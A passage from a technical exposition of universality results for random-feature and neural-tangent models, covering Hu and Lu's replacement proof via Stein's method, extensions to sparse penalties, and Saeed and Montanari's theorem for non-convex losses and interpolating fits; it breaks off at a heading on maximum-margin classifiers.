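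Defilippis and colleagues expect that a relaxation developed for kernel regression would extend their theorem to inputs and weights that are uniform on a sphere or hypercube. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) still assume the original condition and leave relaxing it for random features to future work.

### Heavier tails

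If the inputs are Gaussian and the activation has a bounded slope, the features cannot have heavy tails. Heavier tails arise when the activation grows faster than linearly or the inputs have heavy tails. The random-feature theorems of Hu and Lu and of Saeed and Montanari exclude both cases. In simulations by Louart and colleagues, activations with unbounded slopes agreed only slightly less well with the theory, which suggests that the bounded-slope assumption is stronger than necessary.

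More is known for independent entries, where Oymak and Tropp needed only slightly more than four bounded moments. Four is a natural threshold for bounding ‖X‖ because ‖X‖ is at least as large as the largest entry. If P(|x_ij| > u) falls like u^(−α), the largest of the np entries is of order (np)^(1/α), which grows faster than √n when α < 4.

With squared loss and a ridge penalty, universality can hold even when ‖X‖/√n diverges. Let the entries of X be independent draws from one fixed distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the labels be independent noise of variance s². The expected training loss is s² times the average of 1/(1 + t), where t = xᵀQx, so only the concentration of t matters. The off-diagonal terms of xᵀQx have total variance at most 2·tr(Q²), which is of order 1/n and involves no moments beyond the second. The diagonal part, Σ_j Q_jj·x_j², converges to tr(Q) by the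 weak law of large numbers, which needs only a finite mean for x_j². So the limit 0.618s² for n = p and λ = 1 also holds for Student t entries with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, even though their fourth moment is infinite and ‖X‖/√n diverges.

The weak law applies only if the distribution stays the same as p grows. In Saeed and Montanari's coordinate-vector example, each feature has variance 1 but equals ±√p with probability 1/p and 0 otherwise. Every x has length √p, yet t does not concentrate. When n = p and λ = 1, the leverage of an example is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other examples with the same nonzero coordinate. N is approximately a Poisson variable with mean 1, so t varies by order one from example to example. The limiting training loss of ridge regression on noise labels, with no restriction on θ, is then (1 − 1/e)s² ≈ 0.632s² instead of 0.618s².

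## How does the proof extend to other convex losses?

With squared loss, adding one example to the fit raises nL by r²/(1 + t), and the average of this quotient depends only on second moments. Logistic loss has no such formula, because θ̂ has no closed form. Instead of this quotient, Hu and Lu use a one-dimensional minimisation that involves the new example only through its label, its leave-one-out prediction x_kᵀθ₋k and a version of its leverage. The average of the minimum generally depends on the whole distribution of the prediction, so each replacement step needs a central limit theorem.

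### The assumptions in full

Write ℓ(v, y) for the loss from predicting v when the label is y, and ℓ′, ℓ″ and ℓ‴ for its derivatives in v. With a ridge penalty, n times the training objective is

Σ_i ℓ(x_iᵀθ, y_i) + nλ‖θ‖².

Hu and Lu allow any penalty of the form Σ_j h(√p·θ_j), where the factor √p brings a typical coefficient up to order one. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the weights are independent Gaussian variables of variance 1/d, and n, p and d grow in proportion.
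- The label is y = f(s), where s = βᵀz is the signal. The teacher f may jump, but it grows no faster than a polynomial.
- The loss is non-negative and convex in v. For some constants C and K, |ℓ‴| is at most C(1 + |s|^K) at every v, and ℓ, |ℓ′| and |ℓ″| obey the same bound at v = 0.
- The function h is strongly convex and has a bounded third derivative.
- The activation is odd, with three bounded derivatives.

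Squared loss and logistic loss qualify. The exponential loss exp(−yv) and the fourth-power loss (v − y)⁴ do not, because their third derivatives are unbounded in v.

Under these assumptions, the two training losses satisfy the inequality between probabilities given earlier, with an error term equal to a power of log p, divided by ε√p. Hu and Lu keep these assumptions and this bound in the 2022 journal version. They add that other researchers have since adapted the proof, for instance to classifiers that interpolate the training data with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients and to two-layer networks that learn their features.

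### Reducing one step to a single number

As in the row argument for squared loss, the proof replaces the true features with the surrogate one row at a time, which gives a chain of n + 1 mixed problems. Step k compares two problems that differ only in row k. Each adds one row, either x_k or g_k, to the same leave-one-out problem, whose minimiser is θ₋k.

With squared loss, the leave-one-out objective is exactly quadratic around θ₋k. For other losses, Hu and Lu approximate it by a quadratic with the same curvature matrix at θ₋k. For a ridge penalty that matrix is

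H = Σ_{i≠k} ℓ″(x_iᵀθ₋k, y_i)·x_ix_iᵀ + 2nλI,

where x_i stands for the true or the Gaussian features, depending on the position in the chain. Moving from θ₋k to θ₋k + δ then costs δᵀHδ/2 on the other examples and the penalty. Among all δ that move the prediction for example k by an amount a, the cheapest costs a²/(2γ), where

γ = x_kᵀH⁻¹x_k.

The p-dimensional minimisation therefore reduces to a choice of one number, the new prediction v. Writing u = x_kᵀθ₋k for the leave-one-out prediction, adding example k raises nL by approximately

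M(u; γ) = min_v [ℓ(v, y_k) + (v − u)²/(2γ)].

This function of u is called the Moreau envelope of the loss. The first term is the loss on the new example, and the second is how much adjusting to that example worsens the fit to everything else. When γ is large, the adjustment worsens the rest of the fit only slightly.

For squared loss, H is 2Q⁻¹, so 2γ equals the leave-one-out leverage t. The minimum is then (y_k − u)²/(1 + 2γ) = r²/(1 + t), which is the earlier quotient.

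For logistic loss, we have to find the minimum numerically. With y = 1, u = 0 and γ = 1, the best new prediction is v ≈ 0.40, where the example's own loss is 0.513 and the disturbance adds 0.080. Adding the example therefore raises nL by 0.593. If the coefficients stayed at θ₋k, the increase would be log 2 ≈ 0.693.

### How accurate the quadratic approximation is

The minimiser of the approximate problem is

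θ₋k − ℓ′(v, y_k)·H⁻¹x_k.

The length of x_k is of order √p, and the eigenvalues of H are at least 2nλ, so the coefficients move a distance of order 1/√n. The prediction for another example i moves by ℓ′(v, y_k)·x_iᵀH⁻¹x_k. Since x_k is independent of x_i and H, the product x_iᵀH⁻¹x_k is the prediction for example k from a coefficient vector, H⁻¹x_i, that is independent of x_k and has length about 1/√n. Each of the other predictions therefore moves by only about 1/√n.

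The quadratic approximation leaves out the cubic terms of the loss. Each is of order n^(−3/2), so all n of them together contribute about n^(−1/2) to nL. Hu and Lu prove a bound of this order, up to powers of log p. Their proof uses strong convexity to show that if the gradient of the true objective is small at the approximate minimiser, the true minimiser must be close by. In the scaling used here, the two minimisers differ by about 1/p, while adding the example moves the minimiser by about 1/√p.

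γ still depends on the new row, but H does not, so γ concentrates just as the leverage did, and its average is nearly the same for x_k and g_k. The derivative of M with respect to γ is −ℓ′(v, y_k)²/2, so when the slope of the loss is of order one, a fluctuation of order 1/√p in γ changes the envelope by about 1/√p too. After fixing γ at its average, Hu and Lu only have to compare the average of M(x_kᵀθ₋k; γ) with that of M(g_kᵀθ₋k; γ).

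### Why this comparison needs a central limit theorem

The absolute loss |v − y| is not smooth enough for the theorem, but its envelope has a simple formula. With r = y − u, the envelope is r²/(2γ) when |r| ≤ γ and |r| − γ/2 otherwise. This is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. Two moments of the prediction do not determine the average of either the absolute loss or its envelope.

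When γ = 1, the envelope is always 0.5 if r is ±1 with equal probability, but it averages about 0.425 if r is a standard Gaussian variable. Over n examples, this difference would change L by order one.

A central limit theorem rules this out by showing that x_kᵀθ₋k and g_kᵀθ₋k have nearly the same distribution. The envelope also depends on the label, which is a function of the signal s, so the theorem has to cover the joint distribution of xᵀθ and s.

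Hu and Lu prove the following for a fixed θ and a fixed W. Suppose that the overlaps between weight vectors, their overlaps with β and the errors in their squared lengths are all at most κ/√p. Let φ(v, s) be a test function that is differentiable in v, and suppose that φ and this derivative grow no faster than |v|^K. Here K is a constant of the test function. Then, up to a factor that depends on φ and a power of log p,

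|E φ(xᵀθ, s) − E φ(gᵀθ, s)| ≤ (1/√p + max_j|θ_j|·(1 + κ⁴))·(1 + ‖θ‖^(2K+1))/μ2².

For random weights, κ is at most a power of log p. If the largest coefficient is of order 1/√p, up to logarithms, then so is the whole error. If the largest coefficient is of order p^(−1/4), then so is the bound, and if the coefficient does not tend to zero, the bound gives no information.

Goldt and colleagues had already proved a central limit theorem for the same pair without assuming an odd activation. Hu and Lu give a new proof because they need an explicit dependence on the largest coefficient. Their version also requires only one derivative of the test function in v and none in s, so they can use the envelope itself as the test function even when the labels are the sign of s, which is discontinuous.

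The factor 1/μ2² comes from the method of proof. It is about 36 for tanh and grows without bound as the activation approaches the identity, even though the features are exactly Gaussian at the identity and the result holds trivially there.

### The proof by Stein's method

For a standard Gaussian variable G, integration by parts gives E[Gψ(G)] = E ψ′(G) for every smooth function ψ that does not grow too fast. No other distribution has this property, so Stein's method measures how far a variable u is from standard Gaussian by the difference between E[uψ(u)] and E ψ′(u).

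Let ν² = θᵀΣθ and u = xᵀθ/ν, and leave the signal aside for now. Given a test function φ, choose ψ to solve

ψ′(u) − uψ(u) = φ(νu) − E φ(νG).

If φ and its derivative are bounded, ψ has bounded first and second derivatives. Averaging both sides over u expresses the error in the central limit theorem as E ψ′(u) − E[uψ(u)], which no longer contains φ.

To estimate E[uψ(u)], expand the first u as a sum over features:

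E[uψ(u)] = Σ_j θ_j·E[x_jψ(u)]/ν,

where x_j now denotes the jth feature of a single example. For each j, construct a version u_j of the prediction that is independent of feature j. This means deleting feature j and also removing its influence on the others. If the weight vectors have length one, one replaces every other feature σ(w_kᵀz) by σ(w_kᵀz − ρ_jk·w_jᵀz). The new argument is uncorrelated with w_jᵀz, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent. Since the activation is odd, E x_j = 0, and therefore E[x_jψ(u_j)] = 0.

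We can subtract this zero from the jth term of the sum. With δ_j = u − u_j, a Taylor expansion gives

ψ(u) − ψ(u_j) = δ_jψ′(u) + an error of order δ_j².

The first-order parts of E[uψ(u)] sum to E[χψ′(u)], where χ = Σ_j θ_jx_jδ_j/ν. The remaining steps are to show that χ is close to 1 and that the second-order errors are small.

For example, suppose the features x_j are independent random signs and ‖θ‖ = 1, so that ν = 1. Deleting feature j changes the prediction by δ_j = θ_jx_j, so χ = Σ_j θ_j² = 1 exactly. The second-order errors add up to at most a constant times Σ_j |θ_j|³, which also appeared in Lindeberg's argument. This sum is at most max_j|θ_j|, because the squares of the coefficients sum to 1.

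For random features, χ is random, with mean E u², which is close to 1 because the surrogate has nearly the same covariance as the true features. To bound its variance, Hu and Lu use the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of a standard Gaussian vector by the average squared length of its gradient. The standard deviation of χ is therefore at most about max_j|θ_j|. The Taylor remainder is at most about max_j|θ_j|·Σ_j E δ_j², and the bound on ‖W‖ keeps that sum from growing faster than a power of log p. The final bound therefore depends on the largest coefficient through both the fluctuations of χ and the Taylor remainder.

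To include the signal, split the input into its component along β, which is s, and an independent remainder z̃ perpendicular to β. Each feature then satisfies

σ(w_jᵀz) ≈ σ(w_jᵀz̃) + μ1·s·w_jᵀβ,

because w_jᵀβ is only of order 1/√d. For a given s, the prediction is a known shift, μ1·s·βᵀWθ, plus a sum to which the argument above applies. The pair (xᵀθ, s) is therefore close to jointly Gaussian, with variances θᵀΣθ and 1 and covariance μ1βᵀWθ.

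### From one step to the theorem

The central limit theorem holds for a fixed θ. Hu and Lu can apply it to θ₋k because θ₋k is independent of row k, but they must first show that θ₋k is delocalised, which they call "a nontrivial challenge". They prove that, for almost all random W, the average of the squared largest coefficient is at most (log p)^(7+4K)/p, where K is the growth exponent in the assumption on the loss. This bound is strong enough for a limit theorem but uninformative for problems of practical size, because even with K = 1 it does not fall below 1 until p exceeds about 5 × 10¹⁷.

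One replacement now changes the expected value of nL by about 1/√p. Three errors have this size: the error of the quadratic approximation, the fluctuation of γ and the error of the central limit theorem. Adding them up over the n replacements, as before, gives the theorem's rate of about 1/√p. A sharper central limit theorem alone would not improve this rate, because the other two errors would remain.

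### The fitted predictions themselves are not Gaussian

The argument would break down if it used the prediction of the full fit instead of the leave-one-out prediction. Adding example k changes the coefficients by −ℓ′(v, y_k)·H⁻¹x_k. This vector is short, but it depends on x_k, and its product with x_k is −γℓ′(v, y_k), which is of order one. The new prediction therefore solves

v = u − γℓ′(v, y_k).

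The function that takes u to v is called the proximal operator of the loss. For logistic loss with y = 1 and γ = 1, it moves a prediction of −3 to about −2.11, but a prediction of 3 only to about 3.05. Fitting changes the predictions for badly misclassified examples much more than for correctly classified ones, so a Gaussian distribution of u does not remain Gaussian. With squared loss, v is the weighted average (u + ty)/(1 + t), which explains the two humps that labels of ±1 produce.

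The proximal operator never moves two predictions further apart. Hu and Lu use this to show that |v| ≤ |u| + √(2γℓ(0, y_k)). The fitted prediction can therefore be non-Gaussian, but its tails remain controlled.

They demonstrated the change of shape in a simulation with tanh features, logistic loss and labels equal to the sign of the signal, using d = 600, p = 900 and n = 1,800. They tried ridge penalties of λ = 0.25, 0.0025 and 0.00025 in the scaling used here (1, 10⁻² and 10⁻³ in theirs). For each penalty, they compared a histogram of the fitted predictions on the training data from 10 independent runs with a Gaussian curve of the same mean and variance. None of the distributions was Gaussian, and the discrepancy grew as the penalty shrank. Applying the proximal operator to Gaussian leave-one-out predictions gives the correct limiting distributions.

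The effect of the penalty follows from the formula for v. Since H has no eigenvalue below 2nλ, γ is at most ‖x_k‖²/(2nλ), which is about 0.39 for the largest of the three penalties. The slope of the logistic loss is always less than 1 in absolute value, so fitting moves a typical prediction by less than 0.4. For the two smaller penalties, the bound on γ is 39 and 390. The curvature of the loss on the other examples also reduces γ, but fitting can still move predictions much further than it can with the largest penalty.

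Hu and Lu also plotted the product of each prediction and its label, a product that is positive when the classification is correct. These histograms isolate the effect of fitting less well than histograms of the predictions alone. The label is the sign of a signal correlated with the prediction, so multiplying by it skews the distribution even for a fresh example, whose prediction is Gaussian.

### What the assumptions cost

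The proof requires a smooth loss, which excludes the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yv) used in support vector machines. Hu and Lu suggest working around this by averaging the loss over a small window of width δ. The averaged loss is smooth and differs from the original by at most a constant times δ at every v, so the training loss also changes by at most that much, for both the true features and the surrogate. For a fixed δ, the theorem applies to the smoothed problems. Letting p grow first and then δ shrink shows that the original training losses have the same limit. Getting a convergence rate requires shrinking δ as p grows, which makes the third derivative of the smoothed loss grow without bound, so the resulting rate is slower than 1/√p.

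The assumption of Gaussian inputs is harder to remove, because Stein's argument relies on it to make the other features independent of feature j. With random-sign inputs, for example, subtracting ρ_jk·w_jᵀz from w_kᵀz would leave a remainder that is uncorrelated with w_jᵀz but not independent of it. The error from this dependence would need a separate bound.

The theorem as stated requires an odd activation, which excludes ReLU, and assumes that the label is a noiseless function of one direction of the input.

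Almost every part of the argument relies on strong convexity, which bounds the length of θ̂, keeps H invertible when p exceeds n, and limits how far the minimiser moves at each step. The theorem therefore does not cover fits without a penalty, or penalties such as the sum of absolute values, which has no curvature away from zero.

### Penalties that set coefficients to zero

Bosch, Panahi and colleagues (2023), in *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization*, extend the result to such penalties for squared loss. In the scaling used here, their objective is

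(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − x_iᵀθ)² + (λ_1/√p)·Σ_j |θ_j| + λ‖θ‖².

The factor 1/√p keeps the middle term of order one. The problem is the elastic net when λ_1 and λ are both positive, and the LASSO when λ = 0. The absolute values set some coefficients to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding units of the random layer from the network.

The elastic net is strongly convex but has a corner at zero, which can be smoothed, for example, by replacing |w| with √(w² + δ²). The two functions differ by at most δ. With w = √p·θ_j, the middle term becomes an average over the p coefficients, so the replacement changes the objective by at most λ_1δ, whatever the size of the problem. Bosch and colleagues prove universality for every separable penalty that is a uniform limit of smooth, strongly convex ones, and obtain the elastic net as a special case.

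For the LASSO, Bosch and colleagues start from the elastic net and let the ridge weight λ become small. When p exceeds n, the squared loss is flat in at least p − n directions. Without the ridge term nothing else curves the objective, so a tiny change in the penalty could move the solution a long way. However, the squared loss curves along vectors with few nonzero coordinates if X approximately preserves their lengths, a condition called the restricted isometry property. Panahi and Hassibi had used this property in the same way for matrices with independent sub-Gaussian entries, and Bosch and colleagues prove a similar one for random features.

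Their LASSO theorem therefore also requires the predicted share of nonzero coefficients to be below a threshold that depends on the activation, the penalty, the noise and the ratios between n, p and d. The theorem establishes that this threshold exists but does not give its value, so readers cannot check the condition from the statement alone.

They also extend universality to averages over the fitted coefficients, such as the share close to zero. To do this, they add a small multiple τ of such an average to the objective and differentiate the minimum with respect to τ at τ = 0, just as differentiating with respect to λ gave the data-fit term.

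Unlike Hu and Lu, Bosch and colleagues define each label as a fixed linear combination of the example's own random features plus noise. The surrogate problem applies the same combination to the Gaussian features. Bosch and colleagues state that the earlier theorem still applies to such labels.

The Gaussian problem is harder to solve with these penalties. Applying a Gaussian comparison inequality once removes the randomness of the inputs but leaves a minimisation over p correlated coefficients. For ridge, rotational symmetry simplifies this further, but the absolute values in these penalties depend on the choice of coordinate axes, which breaks the symmetry. Bosch and colleagues rewrite the remaining problem so that they can apply the inequality again, this time to the random weights. This leaves an optimisation over four scalar variables, as in the ridge case.

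They compared this formula with simulations using tanh features, p = d, n + p = 1,000 and noise of variance 0.1. Half of the true coefficients were zero and the rest were equal to one another. With λ_1 = 0.002 and several values of λ, including zero, the training loss and test error averaged over 100 trials followed the predicted curves as p/n varied. The averages deviated visibly only near the peak in test error, at p slightly above n. At λ = 0, the predictions held even for fits with many more examples than features. Such a weak penalty is unlikely to leave only a few nonzero coefficients in those fits, which suggests that the sparsity condition is stronger than necessary.

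## What if the loss is not convex or the model interpolates?

Hu and Lu's replacement argument uses strong convexity to bound how far θ̂ moves when one row of X changes. With a convex loss and the penalty λ‖θ‖², any point where the gradient of the objective has length h lies within h/(2λ) of the minimiser.

A non-convex objective has no such guarantee. The function (θ² − 1)² + εθ has two local minima, near θ = −1 and θ = 1. Changing ε from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the global minimiser from near −1 to near 1 but leaves the minimum value unchanged.

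The minimum changes by at most the largest change in the objective. This bound is too weak for the replacement argument, because exchanging one row can change the objective by order 1/n at some θ, and n such changes could add up to order one. The proof has to show that the changes cancel on average, even though the minimiser's location is unknown.

Saeed and Montanari prove this for a wide class of losses. In the 2022 conference abstract, they presented the result as a theorem about supervised learning, for features with Gaussian projections along vectors whose weight is well spread over the coordinates. The June 2026 revision covers any random optimisation problem whose objective is a sum of n terms, each depending on the unknowns through a few projections of one random vector. In its abstract, they generalise the condition on spread-out vectors and call the new condition "essentially necessary".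 They also say they give a class of learning problems in which the condition is easy to verify, whereas in the 2022 abstract they promised only examples.

### The theorem

The general condition uses a domain of Gaussianity. This is a sequence of sets S of coefficient vectors, one for each p, such that for every bounded Lipschitz function φ,

sup_{θ∈S} |E φ(θᵀx) − E φ(θᵀg)| → 0 as p → ∞.

Here x is a fresh feature vector and g is its Gaussian counterpart. Because of the supremum, even the worst θ in S must give a nearly Gaussian prediction. Each S must also be convex and symmetric (it contains −θ whenever it contains θ). If the features are independent with variance one and sub-Gaussian tails, then for any sequence a_p that tends to zero, the vectors of bounded norm whose coordinates are all at most a_p in absolute value form a domain of Gaussianity.

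Suppose the fit minimises the objective over a closed set C of coefficient vectors with bounded norm. The theorem says that if C lies inside a domain of Gaussianity, then for every bounded Lipschitz function ψ,

E ψ(L(X)) − E ψ(L(G)) → 0.

The other assumptions are mild. The ratio p/n must stay between two positive constants, and the predictions xᵀθ must be sub-Gaussian for θ in C. The penalty must be locally Lipschitz. The loss must be non-negative and either Lipschitz or locally Lipschitz with polynomial growth. The loss does not have to be convex or differentiable, so the absolute loss qualifies without the smoothing that Hu and Lu's theorem would require. The model may also combine several predictions xᵀθ_1, …, xᵀθ_k, as long as k stays fixed while p grows.

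Saeed and Montanari let the labels depend on projections of the feature vector, plus noise. To handle labels that depend on the signal βᵀz, they append the input z to the feature vector and force the d extra coefficients to be zero. The label is then a function of a projection of the longer vector, and the zero coefficients keep the appended inputs out of the fit.

### Two problems in which universality fails

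The coordinate-vector example from the discussion of tails shows why the theorem restricts C. In that example, x is ±√p times a random coordinate vector and every coefficient is ±1/√p, so the absolute loss is always 1, compared with at most about 0.80 for Gaussian features.

All the allowed vectors in this example are perfectly delocalised, so spreading the weight evenly is not enough to make a prediction Gaussian. For these features, xᵀθ is a randomly chosen coordinate of √p·θ with a random sign. It is close to standard Gaussian only if the coordinates of √p·θ, once given random signs, are distributed like Gaussian draws, and the constraint rules out every such θ.

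In the other counterexample, the features are independent random signs. The loss depends only on the prediction t, not on the labels. It equals |1 − |t|| when |t| ≤ 2 and 1 when |t| > 2, so it is zero only at t = ±1. The coefficient vector must have length one.

Setting θ = (1, 0, …, 0) makes every prediction ±1, so the training loss is zero for every n and p. With Gaussian features, every unit vector gives standard Gaussian predictions on fresh data, and the expected loss is

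2·[∫_0^1 (1 − t)ϕ(t)dt + ∫_1^2 (t − 1)ϕ(t)dt + ∫_2^∞ ϕ(t)dt] ≈ 0.52,

where ϕ is the standard Gaussian density. Fitting can push the training loss below 0.52. But a uniform-convergence argument shows that the average loss on the sample differs from 0.52 by at most a constant times √(p/n), simultaneously for all θ. If n/p exceeds some constant, the Gaussian training loss therefore stays above a positive number, and the two problems have different limits.

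If we restricted this second problem to delocalised vectors, the theorem would apply and the training losses would agree, so the whole gap comes from vectors that put much of their weight on a few coordinates. Saeed and Montanari conclude that in both examples the minimum occurs only at vectors θ for which θᵀx is not approximately Gaussian, and that this is "essentially the only mechanism for failure".

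Universality therefore needs a minimiser, or at least a near-minimiser, θ such that the projection of a fresh feature vector onto θ is approximately Gaussian. This is consistent with the earlier finding that predictions on the training data are usually non-Gaussian, because the condition concerns examples that were not used to choose θ.

The condition is sufficient for all the losses in the theorem, but a particular loss may not need it. With squared loss and labels equal to one sign feature, the fresh prediction had two humps and the training loss still matched its Gaussian value. Yaakoubi and colleagues derived a heuristic formula for convex losses that shows where such humps come from. Let m be the average of θ̂ over training sets and C_θ its covariance. The fresh prediction then behaves like

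mᵀx + an independent Gaussian variable of variance tr(C_θ·E[xxᵀ]).

The random part of θ̂ always contributes a Gaussian term, so only the average direction m can cause a departure from Gaussianity. In the sign example, m has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to 0.382, and the Gaussian term has variance 0.065.

### The proof

Saeed and Montanari first replace the minimum with the soft minimum from Chatterjee's method, which physicists call a free energy:

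A(X) = −(1/(bn))·log Σ_θ exp(−bn·F(θ)),

where F(θ) is again the average loss plus the penalty, b is a positive number, and the sum runs over a finite net of points in C with spacing η. The net introduces an error of order η when the loss is Lipschitz. If C is the unit ball and η = 0.1, a net needs at most 21^p points, so for n = p the smoothing error, log(number of points)/(bn), is at most 3.04/b. With b = 300 it is about 0.01 at every problem size. It is therefore enough to compare A(X) with A(G) for fixed η and b.

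The comparison follows the path sin(t)·X + cos(t)·G. Assume mean-zero features, and write

u_i = sin(t)·x_i + cos(t)·g_i and u̇_i = cos(t)·x_i − sin(t)·g_i

for row i and its velocity. Differentiating the free energy gives

dA/dt = (1/n) Σ_i ⟨ℓ′(u_iᵀθ)·u̇_iᵀθ⟩,

where ⟨·⟩ is an average over the net that gives each θ a weight proportional to exp(−bn·F(θ)). Each term is of order one, and the average of n such terms has to vanish in expectation.

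The weights depend on row i, which prevents us from averaging over that row alone. To separate this dependence, take the weights from the leave-one-out problem and denote the resulting average by ⟨·⟩₋i. The full weights equal these weights times exp(−b·ℓ(u_iᵀθ)), up to normalisation, so term i is

⟨ℓ′(u_iᵀθ)·u̇_iᵀθ·exp(−b·ℓ(u_iᵀθ))⟩₋i / s, with s = ⟨exp(−b·ℓ(u_iᵀθ))⟩₋i.

A test function ψ adds the factor ψ′(A), which also depends on row i. Leaving out that row changes A by at most ⟨ℓ(u_iᵀθ)⟩₋i/n, by Jensen's inequality. Using the leave-one-out value in ψ′ therefore introduces an error of only about 1/n.

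The denominator s is harder to handle because it averages over exponentially many vectors θ, so it involves far more projections of x_i than x_i has coordinates. Those projections determine x_i, which is not close to a Gaussian vector, so no central limit theorem can treat all of them jointly.

The polynomial 1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^M solves this problem. As explained earlier, sub-Gaussian tails allow the same M at every problem size. To expand a power s^j, draw j vectors θ_1, …, θ_j independently with the leave-one-out weights. Then s^j is the average, over these draws, of exp(−b·Σ_l ℓ(u_iᵀθ_l)). After the expansion, it remains to bound expectations of the form

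E[ℓ′(uᵀθ_0)·u̇ᵀθ_0·exp(−b·Σ_{l=0}^{j} ℓ(uᵀθ_l))]

for fixed vectors θ_0, …, θ_j in C, with j at most M. Each contains at most M + 1 projections of x, however large p is.

These few projections are jointly close to Gaussian. Since S is convex and symmetric, any linear combination of θ_0, …, θ_j is a bounded multiple of a vector in S, so the same combination of the projections is also nearly Gaussian. Replacing x with an independent copy of g therefore introduces only a vanishing error. After the replacement, u and u̇ are independent because they are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, and since u̇ has mean zero, the expectation is zero.

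The derivative tends to zero for every t when n grows first and then M. Integrating over the path shows that A(X) and A(G) have the same limiting behaviour, and taking b large and η small extends this to the training losses. No step of the proof involves locating the minimiser or tracking its movement. Because the limits are taken in this order, the theorem gives no convergence rate, whereas Hu and Lu's inequality has a rate of about 1/√p.

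### Random features and neural tangent features

For random features with weight vectors drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, a domain of Gaussianity consists of all θ with

|θ_j| ≤ R·p^(−α) for every j, and ‖θ‖ ≤ R,

for any fixed R and any α > 0. With R = 1, α = 1/4 and p = 400, no coefficient may exceed 0.22, while an evenly spread unit vector has entries of 0.05. Minimising a non-convex loss over any closed part of this set gives a universal training loss, provided the activation has mean zero and three bounded derivatives.

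The Gaussianity comes from Hu and Lu's central limit theorem. Saeed and Montanari observed that its proof uses the oddness of σ only to centre the features and to show that their covariance matches that of μ1Wᵀz + μ2ξ. They instead assume that the features are centred and use a surrogate with the exact covariance Σ, so the covariances match by definition. For an activation with a_2 ≠ 0, this surrogate keeps the extra variance along the all-ones vector.

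The corollary constrains the fit, but practitioners usually minimise over all θ. A constraint can only raise the minimum, so the constrained problem gives a universal upper bound on the unconstrained training loss. The matching lower bound requires a proof that a few large coefficients cannot reduce the loss further, and in the sign example they do reduce it.

For independent features, Saeed and Montanari reduce this to two conditions on problems that are almost entirely Gaussian. First, the Gaussian problem must have a delocalised near-minimiser. Second, if a small group of columns keeps its original non-Gaussian entries, no choice of coefficients for that group may push the training loss below the Gaussian limit. The group's size must grow, but more slowly than n. They verify both conditions for convex losses with a ridge penalty and expect similar arguments to work for some bowl-shaped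 non-convex losses.

Their theorem also covers neural tangent features, for which no comparable result existed even with convex losses. A network with m neurons and d inputs has p = md such features, so n and p grow like d² if m grows in proportion to d. The domain of Gaussianity is the set of d by m coefficient matrices T that satisfy the earlier bound, ‖T‖ ≤ R/√d. For m = d, a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, scaled so that the squared entries sum to one, has operator norm about 2/√d and satisfies the bound with R slightly above 2. A matrix with the same sum of squares but only one nonzero column has operator norm 1 and violates the bound for large d.

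The theorem for these features also assumes that σ′(G) has mean zero and is uncorrelated with G. Increasing activations, including tanh and smooth versions of ReLU, have a positive slope on average, so the theorem excludes all of them. Saeed and Montanari make this assumption to simplify their estimates and leave removing it to future work.

### A non-convex simulation

Saeed and Montanari tested the prediction on a problem with label noise and a non-convex loss. Each label was βᵀz plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, clipped to the interval from −1 to 1. They fitted tanh random features by minimising

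(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − tanh(x_iᵀθ))² + λ‖θ‖²,

with n = 200, d = 100 and λ = 0.0002. For y = 1 the loss rises as the prediction falls, but it levels off near 4. A convex function that has started to rise in one direction cannot level off in that direction. They varied p and averaged 100 runs at each value. The true features and the Gaussian surrogate gave almost identical curves for both the training error and the test error, although the two errors were far apart from each other.

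They did not constrain θ in these fits, but they computed the ratio of the fitted θ's largest coefficient to its norm for increasing n with d = p, and found it consistent with the domain of Gaussianity. A parallel experiment with neural tangent features, d = 30 and λ = 0.02 agreed equally well, even though it used tanh, which the theorem for those features excludes. Both experiments leave a gap between theory and simulation, because the theorem describes the global minimum, which numerical optimisation of a non-convex objective may not reach.

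### Interpolation without a penalty

Suppose there is no penalty and p exceeds (1 + δ)n for some fixed δ > 0. The rows of X are then linearly independent with high probability, so for any n predictions there is a θ that produces them. All the examples can therefore attain their smallest possible losses simultaneously. With squared loss, the training loss is zero for both the true features and the surrogate, so its universality is trivial. It is less obvious whether the fitted vector lies in the domain of Gaussianity, which matters for its predictions on new data.

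Infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the labels equally well. Some concentrate their weight on a few coordinates, but we can spread that weight out without changing any training prediction. For example, with a single training example whose features are all ±1, the vector (1, 0, …, 0) gives the prediction x_1, and so does the vector whose jth entry is x_1x_j/p.

Saeed and Montanari prove that this is possible in general. If, with probability tending to one, some minimiser has norm at most K, then for any α < 1/8 there is also a minimiser whose norm is at most a constant times K and whose coordinates are all at most a constant times K·p^(−α). The result holds for random features and for independent sub-Gaussian features when p/n is bounded.

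The construction starts from any minimiser θ and sets its p^(2α) largest coordinates, in absolute value, to zero. The others are each at most ‖θ‖·p^(−α) in size, because otherwise the squares of the largest ones would add up to more than ‖θ‖². Removing the large coordinates changes the n predictions, so the construction then adds the smallest-norm correction on the remaining coordinates that restores the predictions exactly. Such a correction exists because more than n columns remain.

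The proof then has to show that the correction has no large coordinates of its own. Let c_s be column s of X, and let B be the matrix XXᵀ computed from the remaining columns other than s. By the same formula that described adding one column under squared loss, coordinate s of the correction is

Σ_l (c_sᵀB⁻¹c_l)·θ_l / (1 + c_sᵀB⁻¹c_s),

where l runs over the removed coordinates. The denominator is at least 1. Each product c_sᵀB⁻¹c_l is typically of order 1/√p, because c_l is nearly unrelated to the other columns. If every product is at most of order p^(−3α), the p^(2α) terms add up to at most order p^(−α), as required.

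The restriction α < 1/8 is needed because this must hold for every possible set of removed columns at once, since the set depends on the data. With independent features, one product exceeds p^(−3α) with probability about exp(−c·p^(1−6α)), and there are about exp(p^(2α)·log p) possible sets. A union bound over the sets therefore works if 1 − 6α > 2α, which is the same as α < 1/8.

Saeed and Montanari apply the result to a network with two hidden layers and logistic loss. The first layer is random, the output layer is fixed, and training adjusts only the weights between the hidden layers. The second hidden layer has a fixed number of neurons, and its activation must be Lipschitz, bounded, and able to attain its maximum and minimum. A linear function clipped at −1 and 1 meets these conditions. Tanh doesn't, because it approaches 1 without reaching it, so larger weights can always lower the loss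 a little further and no minimiser exists.

### Maximum-margin classifiers

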